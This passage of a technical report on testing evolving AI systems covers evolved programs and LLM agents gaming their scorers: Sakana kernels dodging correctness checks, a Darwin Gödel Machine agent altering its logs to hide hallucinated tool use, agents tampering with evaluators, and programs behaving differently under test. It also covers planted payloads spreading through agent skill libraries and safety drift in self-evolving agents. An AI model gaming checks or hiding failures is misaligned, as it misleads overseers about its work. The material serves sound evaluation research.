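Adversarial training reversed the ranking, putting the ancestor ahead under AutoAttack and even under FGSM, the attack that had guided the search. Measured over all test images, as on RobustBench, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.96% for the evolved network and about 40% for the ancestor. The researchers suggest that the evolved network is harder to train because it has 26.72 million parameters to the ancestor's 3.37 million, and that a training procedure designed for it would help, but they have not tested this. Another possible explanation,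 which they list as an open question, is that different architectures do best after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

The L2 result is better, with the evolved network leading by 10 percentage points although the search had never used an L2 attack. Valentim and colleagues attribute this lead to selection for L∞ robustness, but the network's size could also explain it. A matching search that selected only for clean accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

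### Why the search used a weak attack

Valentim and colleagues used FGSM partly because it needs only one gradient computation per image, which matters when each run evaluates 400 candidates. They also used it because a stronger attack would probably have reduced every candidate's adversarial accuracy to nearly zero, since none had adversarial training. Selection would then have had no differences to act on.

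The PGD results support this prediction but also weaken the case for FGSM. If every candidate has almost no robustness, differences in FGSM accuracy mostly reflect how poorly the single-step attack works against each network. NSGA-mC's high FGSM accuracy in the 2022 tests mostly reflected this weakness in the attack.

A search could use a strong attack with a smaller limit, at which undefended networks may still differ. It could also score each network by the smallest alteration that fools it, which the FAB attack estimates, so even fragile networks would get different scores. Both options would take more computing time. Dong and colleagues describe searches that save time by using fast robustness estimates for most candidates and slow ones for a few. They also describe multi-objective searches, which keep networks with different trade-offs, so nobody has to fix a weight like β in advance.

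### The robustness trap

In preliminary experiments, some of NERO-Net's searches converged on networks that gave nearly every image the same label. Valentim and colleagues call this a "robustness trap". A network that labels every image "frog" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and no attack can change those labels, so its clean accuracy is 10% and its adversarial accuracy is 100%. With β set to 4, it would score 0.11, higher than a real classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 0.5% adversarial accuracy. With equal weights, it would score 0.18, about the same as a classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 10% adversarial accuracy.

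To prevent this, the researchers penalised any network that gave one label to more than 90% of the images, or whose training loss became infinite or undefined. A network that labelled 89% of the images "frog" could still avoid the penalty. Calculating adversarial accuracy over all images would lower the figure for a network that labels every image "frog" from 100% to 10%, directly removing most of its false advantage.

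A network could also score highly through gradient masking, which can leave FGSM with no gradient to follow. The network then keeps all its correct answers, and the fitness formula does not distinguish this from real resistance. The NERO-Net winner did not depend on severe masking of this kind, since PGD broke it by following the same sort of gradient. A search with a different attack or search space might select a network that does.

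### Programs that exploit their scorers

Evolved systems have exploited their scoring for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. Several concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. When used to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every candidate perfect marks.

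Evolution has more to exploit when it runs on physical equipment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which researchers tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. One circuit earned a near-perfect score without generating anything. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds that the scoring software sampled. The score depended on those signals, so the circuit would probably have failed elsewhere.

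Language models can find more elaborate exploits because they can read and rewrite whole programs. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Some of the kernels turned out to be bogus after an outside reader examined them, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later acknowledgement that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

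*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how such an exploit can work. The scoring software runs a trusted program to get the right answer, which may stay in the chip's memory. A candidate that requests memory without clearing it can receive the block containing that answer and pass the check without doing all the computation. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana's follow-up, gives examples of kernels that passed the checks of the existing benchmark KernelBench with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

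AlphaEvolve has similar problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that the system exploited verifiers that tested a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere, a candidate can pass even if it dips below zero between those points. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, one user describes a program that redefined what the length of a list meant. A critique agent now looks for known loopholes before a run starts, but new ones still commonly appear during the run.

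These accounts show what can happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions because they were interesting. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports some rates. Its system, Vesper, evolved programs that place 26 circles in a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best genuine results are about 2.636. Without a check for exploits, the stronger of two models produced programs that scored above 10 billion.

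With the check on, a second agent read each program and barred those that exploited the scorer from becoming parents. It flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, but none of the weaker model's. This suggests that better models find more exploits, although the experiment covered one task, with two runs per set-up. Ishibashi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the check improved the search with the stronger model. After they discarded impossible scores, the best result without the check was equal in one set-up and higher in the other.

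### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The first precaution is to stop candidates from changing the evaluator. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave language-model agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace where they could edit everything, including the evaluation code. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. A scripted attack that read the test data during training still worked, and stopping it required a separate defence.

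The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why locking the scoring code may not be enough. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it as a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code. The resulting agents are stored in an archive, and later agents descend from them. The system's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that no longer claimed to have run a tool when they had not, a failure known as hallucinated tool use. A checking function examined each agent's logs on three tasks and gave a score of up to 2.

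One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached the perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still hallucinated tool use. It had changed its own logging so that the check could no longer detect the hallucinations. This happened even though the checking code was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more frequent when they could see the code. Hiding and protecting the code therefore helped, but the agent still controlled the logs that the code examined. A scorer should collect its own evidence, for example by recording tool calls in the software that runs the tools.

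The same principle applies to image classifiers. If the search can change the preprocessing, the attack software has to apply its perturbation limit before preprocessing. Otherwise, selection will favour the false robustness gains from rescaling seen in NSGA-Net.

Instructions are a weaker precaution than code inspection or isolation. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes prompts that discourage cheating, but treats only those two as enforcement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent interfered with the markers that the check relied on, despite explicit instructions not to change them.

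Even a well-designed system can let agents change how they are scored. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, scored self-modifying agents on results hidden from them. The final agent nevertheless contained a patch that changed how one task's scoring script handled failed tests. The patch repaired a real fault, but an agent with that access could also have made a harmful change. Testers can check for such access before a run by submitting a candidate that deliberately tries to alter its score.

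### Measuring with attacks the search has never used

Protecting the scorer does not help if the test is too narrow, as in NERO-Net. The final measurement should therefore use a held-out attack, meaning one kept out of training, selection and admission, and it should differ in kind from the attack used for selection. For a network selected with FGSM, a sensible choice would be an attack with an L2 limit plus AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search.

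Held-out tests can still mislead if candidates can detect them. Lehman and colleagues report a case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria's experiments with self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the software tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the programs evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs, which were always the same.

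Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Some programs used their faster method only part of the time, so some of them passed by chance and copied themselves quickly afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage during normal operation and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026), a security analysis, argues that selection could favour agents that behave safely only during evaluation. This could happen without any intention to deceive if safe behaviour lowers an agent's fitness score. The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but the same mechanism operated in Ofria's programs, which are far simpler than a language model. Held-out tests should therefore look like ordinary use, and owners should compare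 test behaviour with records from actual use.

### The gap at each generation

A single held-out measurement at the end doesn't show when a search went wrong. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, track a gap throughout the search:

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

Here c is a candidate program, s_val is its pass rate on the tests used for selection, and s_test is its pass rate on held-out tests. SpecBench has 30 programming tasks. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires.

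On one task, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. An early candidate was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate recognised the visible test programs and looked up their answers in a stored table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected this candidate over the real compiler. Anyone who saw only the visible score would have thought the search was making excellent progress, while the gap between the visible and held-out scores grew from 10 percentage points to 97.

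Longer searches often make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examined thousands of attempts to optimise code and counted those in which the visible score improved but the held-out result did not. Their share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agent to criticise its own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some GPU kernel cases, but had no consistent effect on the other type of task and sometimes made the problem worse.

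A large gap between visible and held-out test scores can come from an incomplete program rather than from cheating. One database program in SpecBench passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones because its features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that stronger models had smaller gaps. These findings are compatible with Vesper's results, because Vesper's check counted programs that exploited the scorer, while SpecBench's gap also includes incomplete programs.

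Adding harder tests to the visible set reduced the average gap on the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

For an image classifier, testers can separate two causes of the gap by measuring each generation's best network three times. Suppose the network keeps 40% accuracy under FGSM on the images used for selection, 37% under FGSM on fresh images, and 2% under AutoAttack on those fresh images. The first drop, of 3 percentage points, comes from the particular images used for selection, including the luck of being the best of many candidates. The second, of 35 points, comes from the choice of attack. Using more images for selection would reduce only the first drop. All three accuracies should be measured as shares of all images, or changes in clean accuracy will distort the comparison.

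The trend matters more than any single value, because held-out tests are often harder from the start. If both scores rise together, selection is probably producing real robustness. If the selection score rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, continuing the search is unlikely to help. The owner may then be tempted to go back to the generation with the best held-out score, but that would use the held-out attack for selection, and the final figure would need another attack and fresh images. (Even without such a choice, repeated use gradually wears out a held-out set.)

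Srikanth and colleagues report an encouraging result. Their system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven. The agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the system selected rewrites using separate scores calculated on hidden data. The researchers then tested agents from three points in the lineage on writing GPU kernels, a type of task not used in selection. The share of cases in which an agent improved its visible score without a matching real improvement fell from 55% to 39% and then to 32%.

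Selecting on hidden results may therefore discourage exploits even on new types of task, but the evidence is thin. The test had only 38 cases, so the fall was from 21 cases to 12, and all the agents came from one run. Srikanth and colleagues did not run the same search with selection on visible scores, which would show whether the hidden scores made the difference. They also warn that noisy scores can lead the system to accept a worse agent, and all later versions would then descend from it.

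### Looking at the winners

Many of these exploits were discovered only when somebody examined a successful candidate. Researchers connected an oscilloscope to the supposed oscillator and saw that its output was unstable. An outside reader exposed the false CUDA speedups by examining the kernels. The GenProg team found its broken programs by inspecting them manually after many perfect scores suddenly appeared.

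Nobody can inspect every candidate, so it makes sense to start with those that set a new record by a large margin. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which creatures evolved in a physics simulation suddenly improved their jumping scores almost tenfold. The score measured how high the part of the body that started lowest rose, which the researchers had chosen because earlier creatures scored well just by being tall. The new creatures were long poles that fell over headfirst and swung their feet into the air. A repaired scorer therefore needs the same scrutiny as a new one.

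The inspector can read a program's code to check whether it interacts with the scorer or the scorer's stored answers or logs. For an agent, the inspector can read the changes from its parent, which are usually shorter than the full code and show what produced the jump. A network's weights are much harder to read, so the inspector has to examine its behaviour instead. Counting how often it gives each label would expose the "frog" network, and a gradient-free attack would help to expose gradient masking.

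## Following an attack across generations

Examining a successful candidate can reveal a payload that an attacker planted, but not whether later versions will inherit it. A payload spreads when the system selects, copies and recombines the candidates that carry it, and these processes stop when testers freeze a version. Testers therefore have to plant a payload and let the system evolve to find out what happens to it over time.

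### Planting a marker and withdrawing the attacker

The experiment has six steps:

1. Freeze a starting version and make several identical copies.
2. In some of the copies, plant a payload at one chosen point in the loop, such as the archive or the job records. It should do something harmless and unmistakable.
3. Withdraw the attacker.
4. Let every copy evolve on ordinary tasks with its normal settings.
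5. At regular intervals, record whether the payload is still anywhere in the system, what share of candidates or skills carry it, and whether it still acts when its trigger appears.
6. Make the same measurements on the copies without a payload. These are the control runs.

In the accounts agent, the payload could be a tool that makes no payments but writes a unique code to a separate log whenever an invoice has a certain reference code. The testers act as the supplier, keep to the two-week budget in the threat model, and then stop. The agent continues to handle ordinary invoices and revise its tools. Every 30 jobs, the testers copy the agent, switch off updates in the copy, give it an invoice with the reference code and check the log. They do the same with the purchasing agent, which shares the tool folder.

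If the working agent handled the test invoice instead, the system might learn from it at the next review, and the testers would be helping the payload persist.

Testers should also decide in advance whether withdrawing the attacker means only that the attacker stops sending material, or also that the owner deletes everything the attacker sent. *SkillJack* reports a test of deletion on 25 tasks. Skills derived from poisoned records led to policy violations on 10 tasks before the researchers deleted the records and on 8 afterwards. Deleting the records therefore did little, but the skill library did not evolve further between the two measurements.

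A text search can miss carriers, because a system can reword a skill and keep its effect. Records of each candidate's parents help, as NEAT's connection numbers do for networks. A copy may also carry the payload without running it. In *EVOMAL*, one model writing tools in Python copied the planted pattern on 39.9% of tasks, but the payload ran on 32.0%. Carriers may return even after the count reaches zero, because an archive can bring back discarded material.

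A harmless payload is a fair substitute for a harmful one only if it spreads similarly. *EVOMAL* offers some evidence that it does. Replacing code that stole credentials with code that only sent a timestamp made no clear difference to how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the payload. *EVOMAL* ran its harmful payloads in a sandbox with fake credentials, where they could contact only a server on the same machine.

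### What happened after the attacker left

The five-round experiment in *EVOMAL* comes close to this design. A coding agent had a library of 232 ordinary skills and eight planted ones. In each round, the agent worked through programming tasks and wrote new skills, using the ones it retrieved as examples. The software then replaced half of the ordinary skills with the new ones. After the initial round, the researchers removed all eight planted skills and ran five more rounds. They repeated this with six models.

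The table compares the outcome with a separate single-round test on 153 tasks, which measured how often the agent wrote a new skill containing the planted pattern.

| Model | Tasks with an infected new skill, single-round test | Infection rate in round 5, relative to round 0 | Average growth per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 1.97 times | 1.145 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 1.19 times | 1.035 |
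| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 0.92 times | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.50 times | 0.871 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 0.03 times | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 0.02 times | 0.457 |

DeepSeek looked like the most dangerous model in the single-round test, but its infection rate fell almost to zero once the planted skills were gone. Qwen's infection rate nearly doubled to 68%, sustained entirely by skills the agent had written itself.

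The researchers tried to predict these outcomes with a branching process, the kind of model that epidemiologists use for infections. The average number of infected skills that one infected skill produces in the next round is

ρ = c · q · φ

Here c is the probability that the agent copies the pattern from a skill it retrieves, q is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill, and φ is the share of new skills that enter the next library. An infection should grow if ρ is above 1 and die out if ρ is below 1.

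For DeepSeek, the separate measurements gave 0.450 × 12.30 × 0.995 = 5.51, which predicts rapid growth, but the observed figure was 0.457. The predictions were too high for all six models, by factors of about 1.5 to 12. One reason is that the researchers measured q by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library. In the evolving library, that skill had to compete with everything else the agent had written. DeepSeek's infected skills did not come up once in 765 later tasks, while those of the four models with slower decline or growth came up between 287 and 741 times. The researchers have not established exactly what crowded out DeepSeek's skills. Still, the failed prediction is a good argument for running the whole process, because three sensible measurements of its parts gave the wrong answer.

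The rate at which skills are replaced also affects how far an infection spreads. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the planted skills in the library and varied the share of the other skills that DeepSeek replaced each round. At 25%, infection stayed near its single-round level. At 50%, it levelled off around 53% of tasks, and at 75%, it reached 60.1% and was still rising in the fifth round. A tracing experiment that slows evolution to make it easier to follow could therefore miss an infection that would spread in normal use.

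Whether a surviving payload still has an effect depends partly on how the system loads it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares attacks on memory in Hermes and OpenClaw, the two assistants from the earlier test of 40 payloads. Hermes puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. On average, attacks wrote to memory in 66.67% of cases in Hermes and 34.25% in OpenClaw. Successful writes influenced a later session 64.70% of the time in Hermes and 17.40% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the averages gives rough rates of 43% and 6% for attacks that both wrote to memory and influenced a later session.

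An unused entry can become active again if the system later changes how it retrieves memory. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path proves an attack, while proving recovery requires checking every place where the payload could reactivate. They found little evidence about what happens when a system resumes evolving after a repair. Testers can study this by removing the payload halfway through the tracing experiment and continuing to look for it.

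### The arithmetic of spread

How fast a payload spreads depends on how it affects the number of descendants its carriers leave. Suppose a share p of the population carries it, and each carrier leaves 1 + s times as many descendants as a non-carrier. In the next generation, the carriers' share is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (p(1 + s) + 1 − p)

The odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers, follow a simpler rule:

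p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) · p/(1 − p)

A 10% advantage therefore multiplies the odds by 1.1 in every generation. If 1% of the population carries the payload at the start, the odds are 1 to 99. The odds reach 1 to 1 when half the population carries it, so the number of generations t satisfies 1.1ᵗ = 99. That gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2, so the payload passes 50% in generation 49.

| Generation | 10% advantage | No effect on fitness (average of many runs) | 5% cost |
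| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.60% |
| 25 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.28% |
| 49 | 51.9% | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 1.0% | 0.006% |

The early growth is easy to miss. A tester who stopped after ten generations and examined 20 random candidates would have about a 60% chance of finding no carriers, even though the payload was on course to take over.

The middle column doesn't show how widely outcomes differ. In a population of fixed size, one current candidate will eventually be the ancestor of the whole population. If the payload has no effect on fitness, and variation neither adds nor removes it, every candidate has the same chance of being that ancestor. The payload's probability of takeover therefore equals its starting share. If 1 candidate in 100 carries it, it takes over with probability 1% and otherwise disappears. This case matters because a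 dormant backdoor may have almost no effect on fitness. With a starting share of 1%, five experimental runs would have a 95% chance of showing no takeover.

Chance also affects helpful payloads while they are rare. Suppose a carrier leaves 1.1 carrying offspring on average, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The probability η that its line eventually dies out is the smaller solution of

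η = exp(1.1(η − 1))

which is about 0.82. Most single carriers therefore leave no lasting line despite their 10% advantage. With ten independent carriers, the probability that all ten lines die out is only about 14%. An experiment that plants one copy and sees it vanish says little about what would happen if an attacker planted ten.

A payload can gain a 10% advantage in descendants without raising its carriers' scores by 10%. In DENSER's three-network tournaments, for example, only the ranking matters. Suppose carriers score slightly higher than every non-carrier. A carrier then wins any tournament that includes one, so if a share p of the population carries the payload, the share of parents that carry it is 1 − (1 − p)³. Starting from 1%, and ignoring mutation and crossover, the share rises to 3%, 9%, 24% and 56% in four generations. If the scores are precise, a fraction of a percentage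 point in accuracy could be enough.

Testers have to measure the payload's effect on fitness as well as count its carriers. They can score the same version with and without the payload, repeating the comparison until they can distinguish a small effect from noise. They should also count descendants during the run, since selection may turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in the number of descendants. If a harmless marker used in place of the payload runs faster or fails fewer tests than the real payload would, it may spread when the real one would not.

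A payload can also benefit from whatever it is attached to. Suppose a poisoned tool handles invoices so well that the tool alone would give its carriers a 15% advantage, while the payload alone would give them a 5% disadvantage. Carriers of both have a net advantage of about 9% (1.15 × 0.95 ≈ 1.09), so the payload spreads with the tool. Testers can separate the two effects by adding runs with the same tool but no payload. *EVOMAL* included this comparison in its single-round test. Without the payload, its detector still registered copying on 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks, depending on the model, so part of the apparent infection did not depend on the payload. The published five-round results do not include this comparison.

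### Safety can decline without an attacker

Evolution can also make a system less safe when nobody is attacking it. Drift is a change in robustness or safety that comes from the system's own evolution. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls harmful drift "misevolution" and measures it in several types of agent.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of evolution on ordinary software problems. It stored strategies and lessons from its work, while the language model's weights stayed the same. Researchers tested the agent on 160 requests to write malicious code, both before and after evolution. Before evolution, it refused 159 requests (99.4%), and one attack (0.6%) succeeded. With the evolved memory in its prompt, it refused only 87 (54.4%), and 33 attacks (20.6%) succeeded. The other 40 responses were neither refusals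 nor successful attacks.

If someone had poisoned this agent before its three rounds, a tester using a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole fall of 45 percentage points to the poison.

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised refusals to 66.9% and cut attack success to 13.1%. The agent was still much less safe than before it evolved.

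Shao and colleagues also followed two systems over time. In one, models with 7 billion parameters trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated. The researchers tested safety every 10 steps and found a gradual decline. In the other, a customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, storing its experiences and the customers' ratings. The researchers gave it 10 test queries every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed.

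Based on the logs, this seems to have happened because the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings. A single test at round 100 would have found the problem but not when it began. However, with only 10 queries per check, one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by 10 percentage points, so the curve shows the change only coarsely.

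Their experiments with tools show another way that later use can be unsafe. An agent received a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, then a similar task in which using the tool could be dangerous. For example, it might write a tool that unpacks archive files and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time. This total consists of 34.5% in which the tool was vulnerable and 31.0% in which the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Inspecting new tools would have missed nearly half of the failures.

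The 65.5% does not measure drift, because the published comparison leaves out agents that solved the second task from scratch, and those agents might have made some of the same mistakes. A further test does not involve drift either, because it had an attacker. The researchers hid malicious code in public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time.

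### Is the experience itself to blame?

The coding agent's memory lengthened its prompt as well as adding advice, so the extra length might have weakened its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on other agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or following instructions in a simulated home. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

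The rate rose for every model on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the other two benchmarks, the increases ranged from under 2 to nearly 12 percentage points.

For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same average length. In this version of the test, which used agents that updated their memory as they worked, GPT-4o's rate was 37% before evolution, 51% with the experience and 38% with the longer instructions. The other models showed a similar pattern. This is strong evidence that the content of the experience caused most of the decline. The memories described how to complete tasks, and agents applied that advice to tasks they should have refused.

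Safety fell early in these runs and did not return to its starting level. The researchers checked it every 10 steps for web agents and every 20 for household agents. In one longer run of more than 800 steps, an agent's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to over 55%. That is a small change for a test with 657 cases, and it comes from only one model.

The tasks an agent encounters also affect how it drifts. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals of harmful tasks to an agent's memory, its safety declined less, but it also failed more harmless tasks by refusing them. Retrieving more memories at a time made agents less safe, even when every memory was harmless. Control runs therefore need the same task mix and memory settings as the attacked runs. A control agent that gets easier or safer work could drift less and make the attack look more harmful than it was.

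### Comparing with an agent that does not evolve

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) criticises Shao and colleagues for not establishing that evolution, rather than chance, caused particular failures. Its benchmark gives a personal assistant a series of ordinary tasks it can learn from, then safety tests. A paired assistant does the same work but cannot update itself.

In the final set of tests, the evolving assistants failed 316 of 720 and the non-evolving ones failed none. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the software searched for tests that the non-evolving assistant passed and the evolving one failed. Across all the candidate tests, which are more informative, evolving assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and non-evolving ones failed 833 of 3,435 (24.3%).

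The difference of about 8 percentage points may still be too high, since the search was already favouring tests that separated the two assistants. But it gives a better sense of the effect's size than 316 against zero. One pair of runs can also be misleading, since only the evolving assistant failed on 514 candidate tests, while only the non-evolving assistant failed on 242 others.

Testers can measure drift by comparing an evolving system with a copy that doesn't evolve. To measure the effect of an attack, they need to compare the attacked system with a copy that evolves without the attack. To attribute the effect to a particular memory or tool, they also need to compare two versions that differ only in that item.

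### Subtracting drift from an attack

Suppose the company wants to know whether a poisoned tool makes its accounts agent generally worse at spotting fraud. It starts ten runs from the same version of the agent, plants the tool in five of them, and lets all ten evolve for 30 rounds. It then tests each final version on the same 500 fraudulent invoices. The table shows the share of these invoices that the agent paid, with invented numbers.

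| | Starting version | The five runs after 30 rounds | Average after 30 rounds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control runs | 4% | 15%, 18%, 20%, 22%, 25% | 20% | +16 points |
| Attacked runs | 4% | 24%, 27%, 31%, 33%, 35% | 30% | +26 points |

The effect of the attack is the change in the attacked runs minus the change in the control runs:

(30 − 4) − (20 − 4) = 10 percentage points

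The attack accounts for 10 of the 26 points, including indirect effects such as the poisoned tool influencing which other tools the agent later kept. The company should report both this figure and the other 16 points, since an agent that pays a fifth of fraudulent invoices needs fixing whether or not anybody attacked it.

Subtracting the control agents' result becomes less informative near the top or bottom of the scale. If the control agents already paid 95% of the fraudulent invoices, an attack could add at most 5 points, however much it would have added in a system that paid fewer of them. Measurements from earlier checkpoints would help in that case.

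### Why testers must repeat the whole run

With only one run of each kind, the company could have reached very different conclusions depending on which runs it got. With the control run that ended at 25% and the attacked run that ended at 24%, the poison would have seemed slightly beneficial. With the control run that ended at 15% and the attacked run that ended at 35%, the attack's apparent effect would have been 20 points, twice the average.

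More invoices would not solve this problem, because all 500 answers from a run come from the same evolved memory and tools. Extra invoices would measure that one version more precisely but would not show how another run would have turned out. Chance events early on can make runs develop differently, as one generous refund apparently did in the customer service experiment. Das and colleagues note that agents can diverge even when they receive identical tasks, so using the same task order reduces the differences between runs but does not remove them.

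If the company treats each run as one observation, a standard t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 percentage points for the effect of the attack. If it instead treats the 2,500 invoices on each side as independent, the interval shrinks to about 7.6 to 12.4 points, which is too narrow because it leaves out most of the variation between runs.

Published experiments often have this weakness. The figures for the coding agent's loss of refusals come from 160 requests, but all of them tested the same evolved memory. *EVOMAL* treats every task as independent in its statistics. That is reasonable when each task starts with the same library, but in the five-round runs, one infected skill could affect many later tasks. The very large differences between Qwen and DeepSeek are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma's growth of 3.5% per round is much less certain, and repeating the experiment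 might show a decline.

Whole runs are expensive, so testers have to choose between evolving more agents and testing each one more thoroughly. Suppose the true share of fraudulent invoices that an agent pays averages 20% across runs, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Testing the agent from one run on 2,500 fraudulent invoices estimates that average with a standard error of about 4.1 points. Testing agents from 25 runs on 100 invoices each uses the same number of invoices and reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. Evolving 25 agents costs far more than evolving one, but even a tester who can afford only a few runs should spend any spare money on another run before buying more test invoices.

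## Keeping the attacker as adaptive as the system

If the company tests the accounts agent on the same 500 fraudulent invoices every month, the results will gradually become less informative. An invoice that exploits a particular tool stops working when the agent replaces that tool, even if the agent is no more careful than before. If the company has been keeping changes that improved the score, the agent may also have adapted to these particular invoices. And none of the 500 can exploit a tool that the agent acquired after they were written. Yan and colleagues similarly expect any fixed method of attack to become less effective against teams of agents, because the teams' tools and workflows keep changing. A falling attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safer.

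Nasr and colleagues beat published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. When the system evolves, testers have to adapt the attack again for every version, and the obvious way is to let the attacker evolve too. That keeps the attacks up to date, but it makes the results harder to interpret because both the attacker and the system are changing.

### When both sides change

In coevolution, the fitness of one population depends on another population that is also evolving. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes an early example, Paredis's program for placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. One population held possible arrangements and the other held constraints, and the two behaved like prey and predators in an arms race. The review criticizes Paredis's article for not measuring the program's performance properly.

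Performance is hard to measure because each score depends on the opponent. If attacks on the accounts agent succeed 30% of the time all year, the agent and the attacker may have improved at the same rate, or neither may have improved. They may also be repeating a cycle in which the agent drops a defence that current attackers no longer test, an attacker rediscovers the old trick, and the agent has to learn the defence again. Improvement that leaves the score flat is known as the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

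Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress against current opponents from historical progress against earlier opponents and global progress against new ones. In the experiments they review, populations most often cycled, repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. None of the experiments had shown long-term global progress. A monthly test with the latest attacker measures at most local progress, but the company needs protection against attackers it has never faced.

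### Testing every version against every attacker

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. To do this for the accounts agent, testers have to keep a frozen copy of every version and of every attack program. They can then run any attacker against any version. The table below uses invented numbers to show the share of such attempts that led to a fraudulent payment.

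| | January attacker | February attacker | March attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January version | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| February version | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| March version | 70% | 12% | 30% |

Each attacker trained against the version from its own month, so the diagonal shows the results of the ordinary monthly test. All three are 30%, and a manager who saw only those results would think nothing had changed.

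In the first column, January's attacker succeeds 30% of the time against January's agent, 10% against February's and 70% against March's. The agent fixed a weakness in February and lost the fix in March. Perhaps it rewrote the tool that compared account numbers with earlier invoices, and no recent attack had tampered with account numbers. March's attacker didn't exploit the weakness because it descended from February's, which already used a different trick. March's agent fails at least 70% of the time against a known attacker, more than twice the rate in the monthly report.

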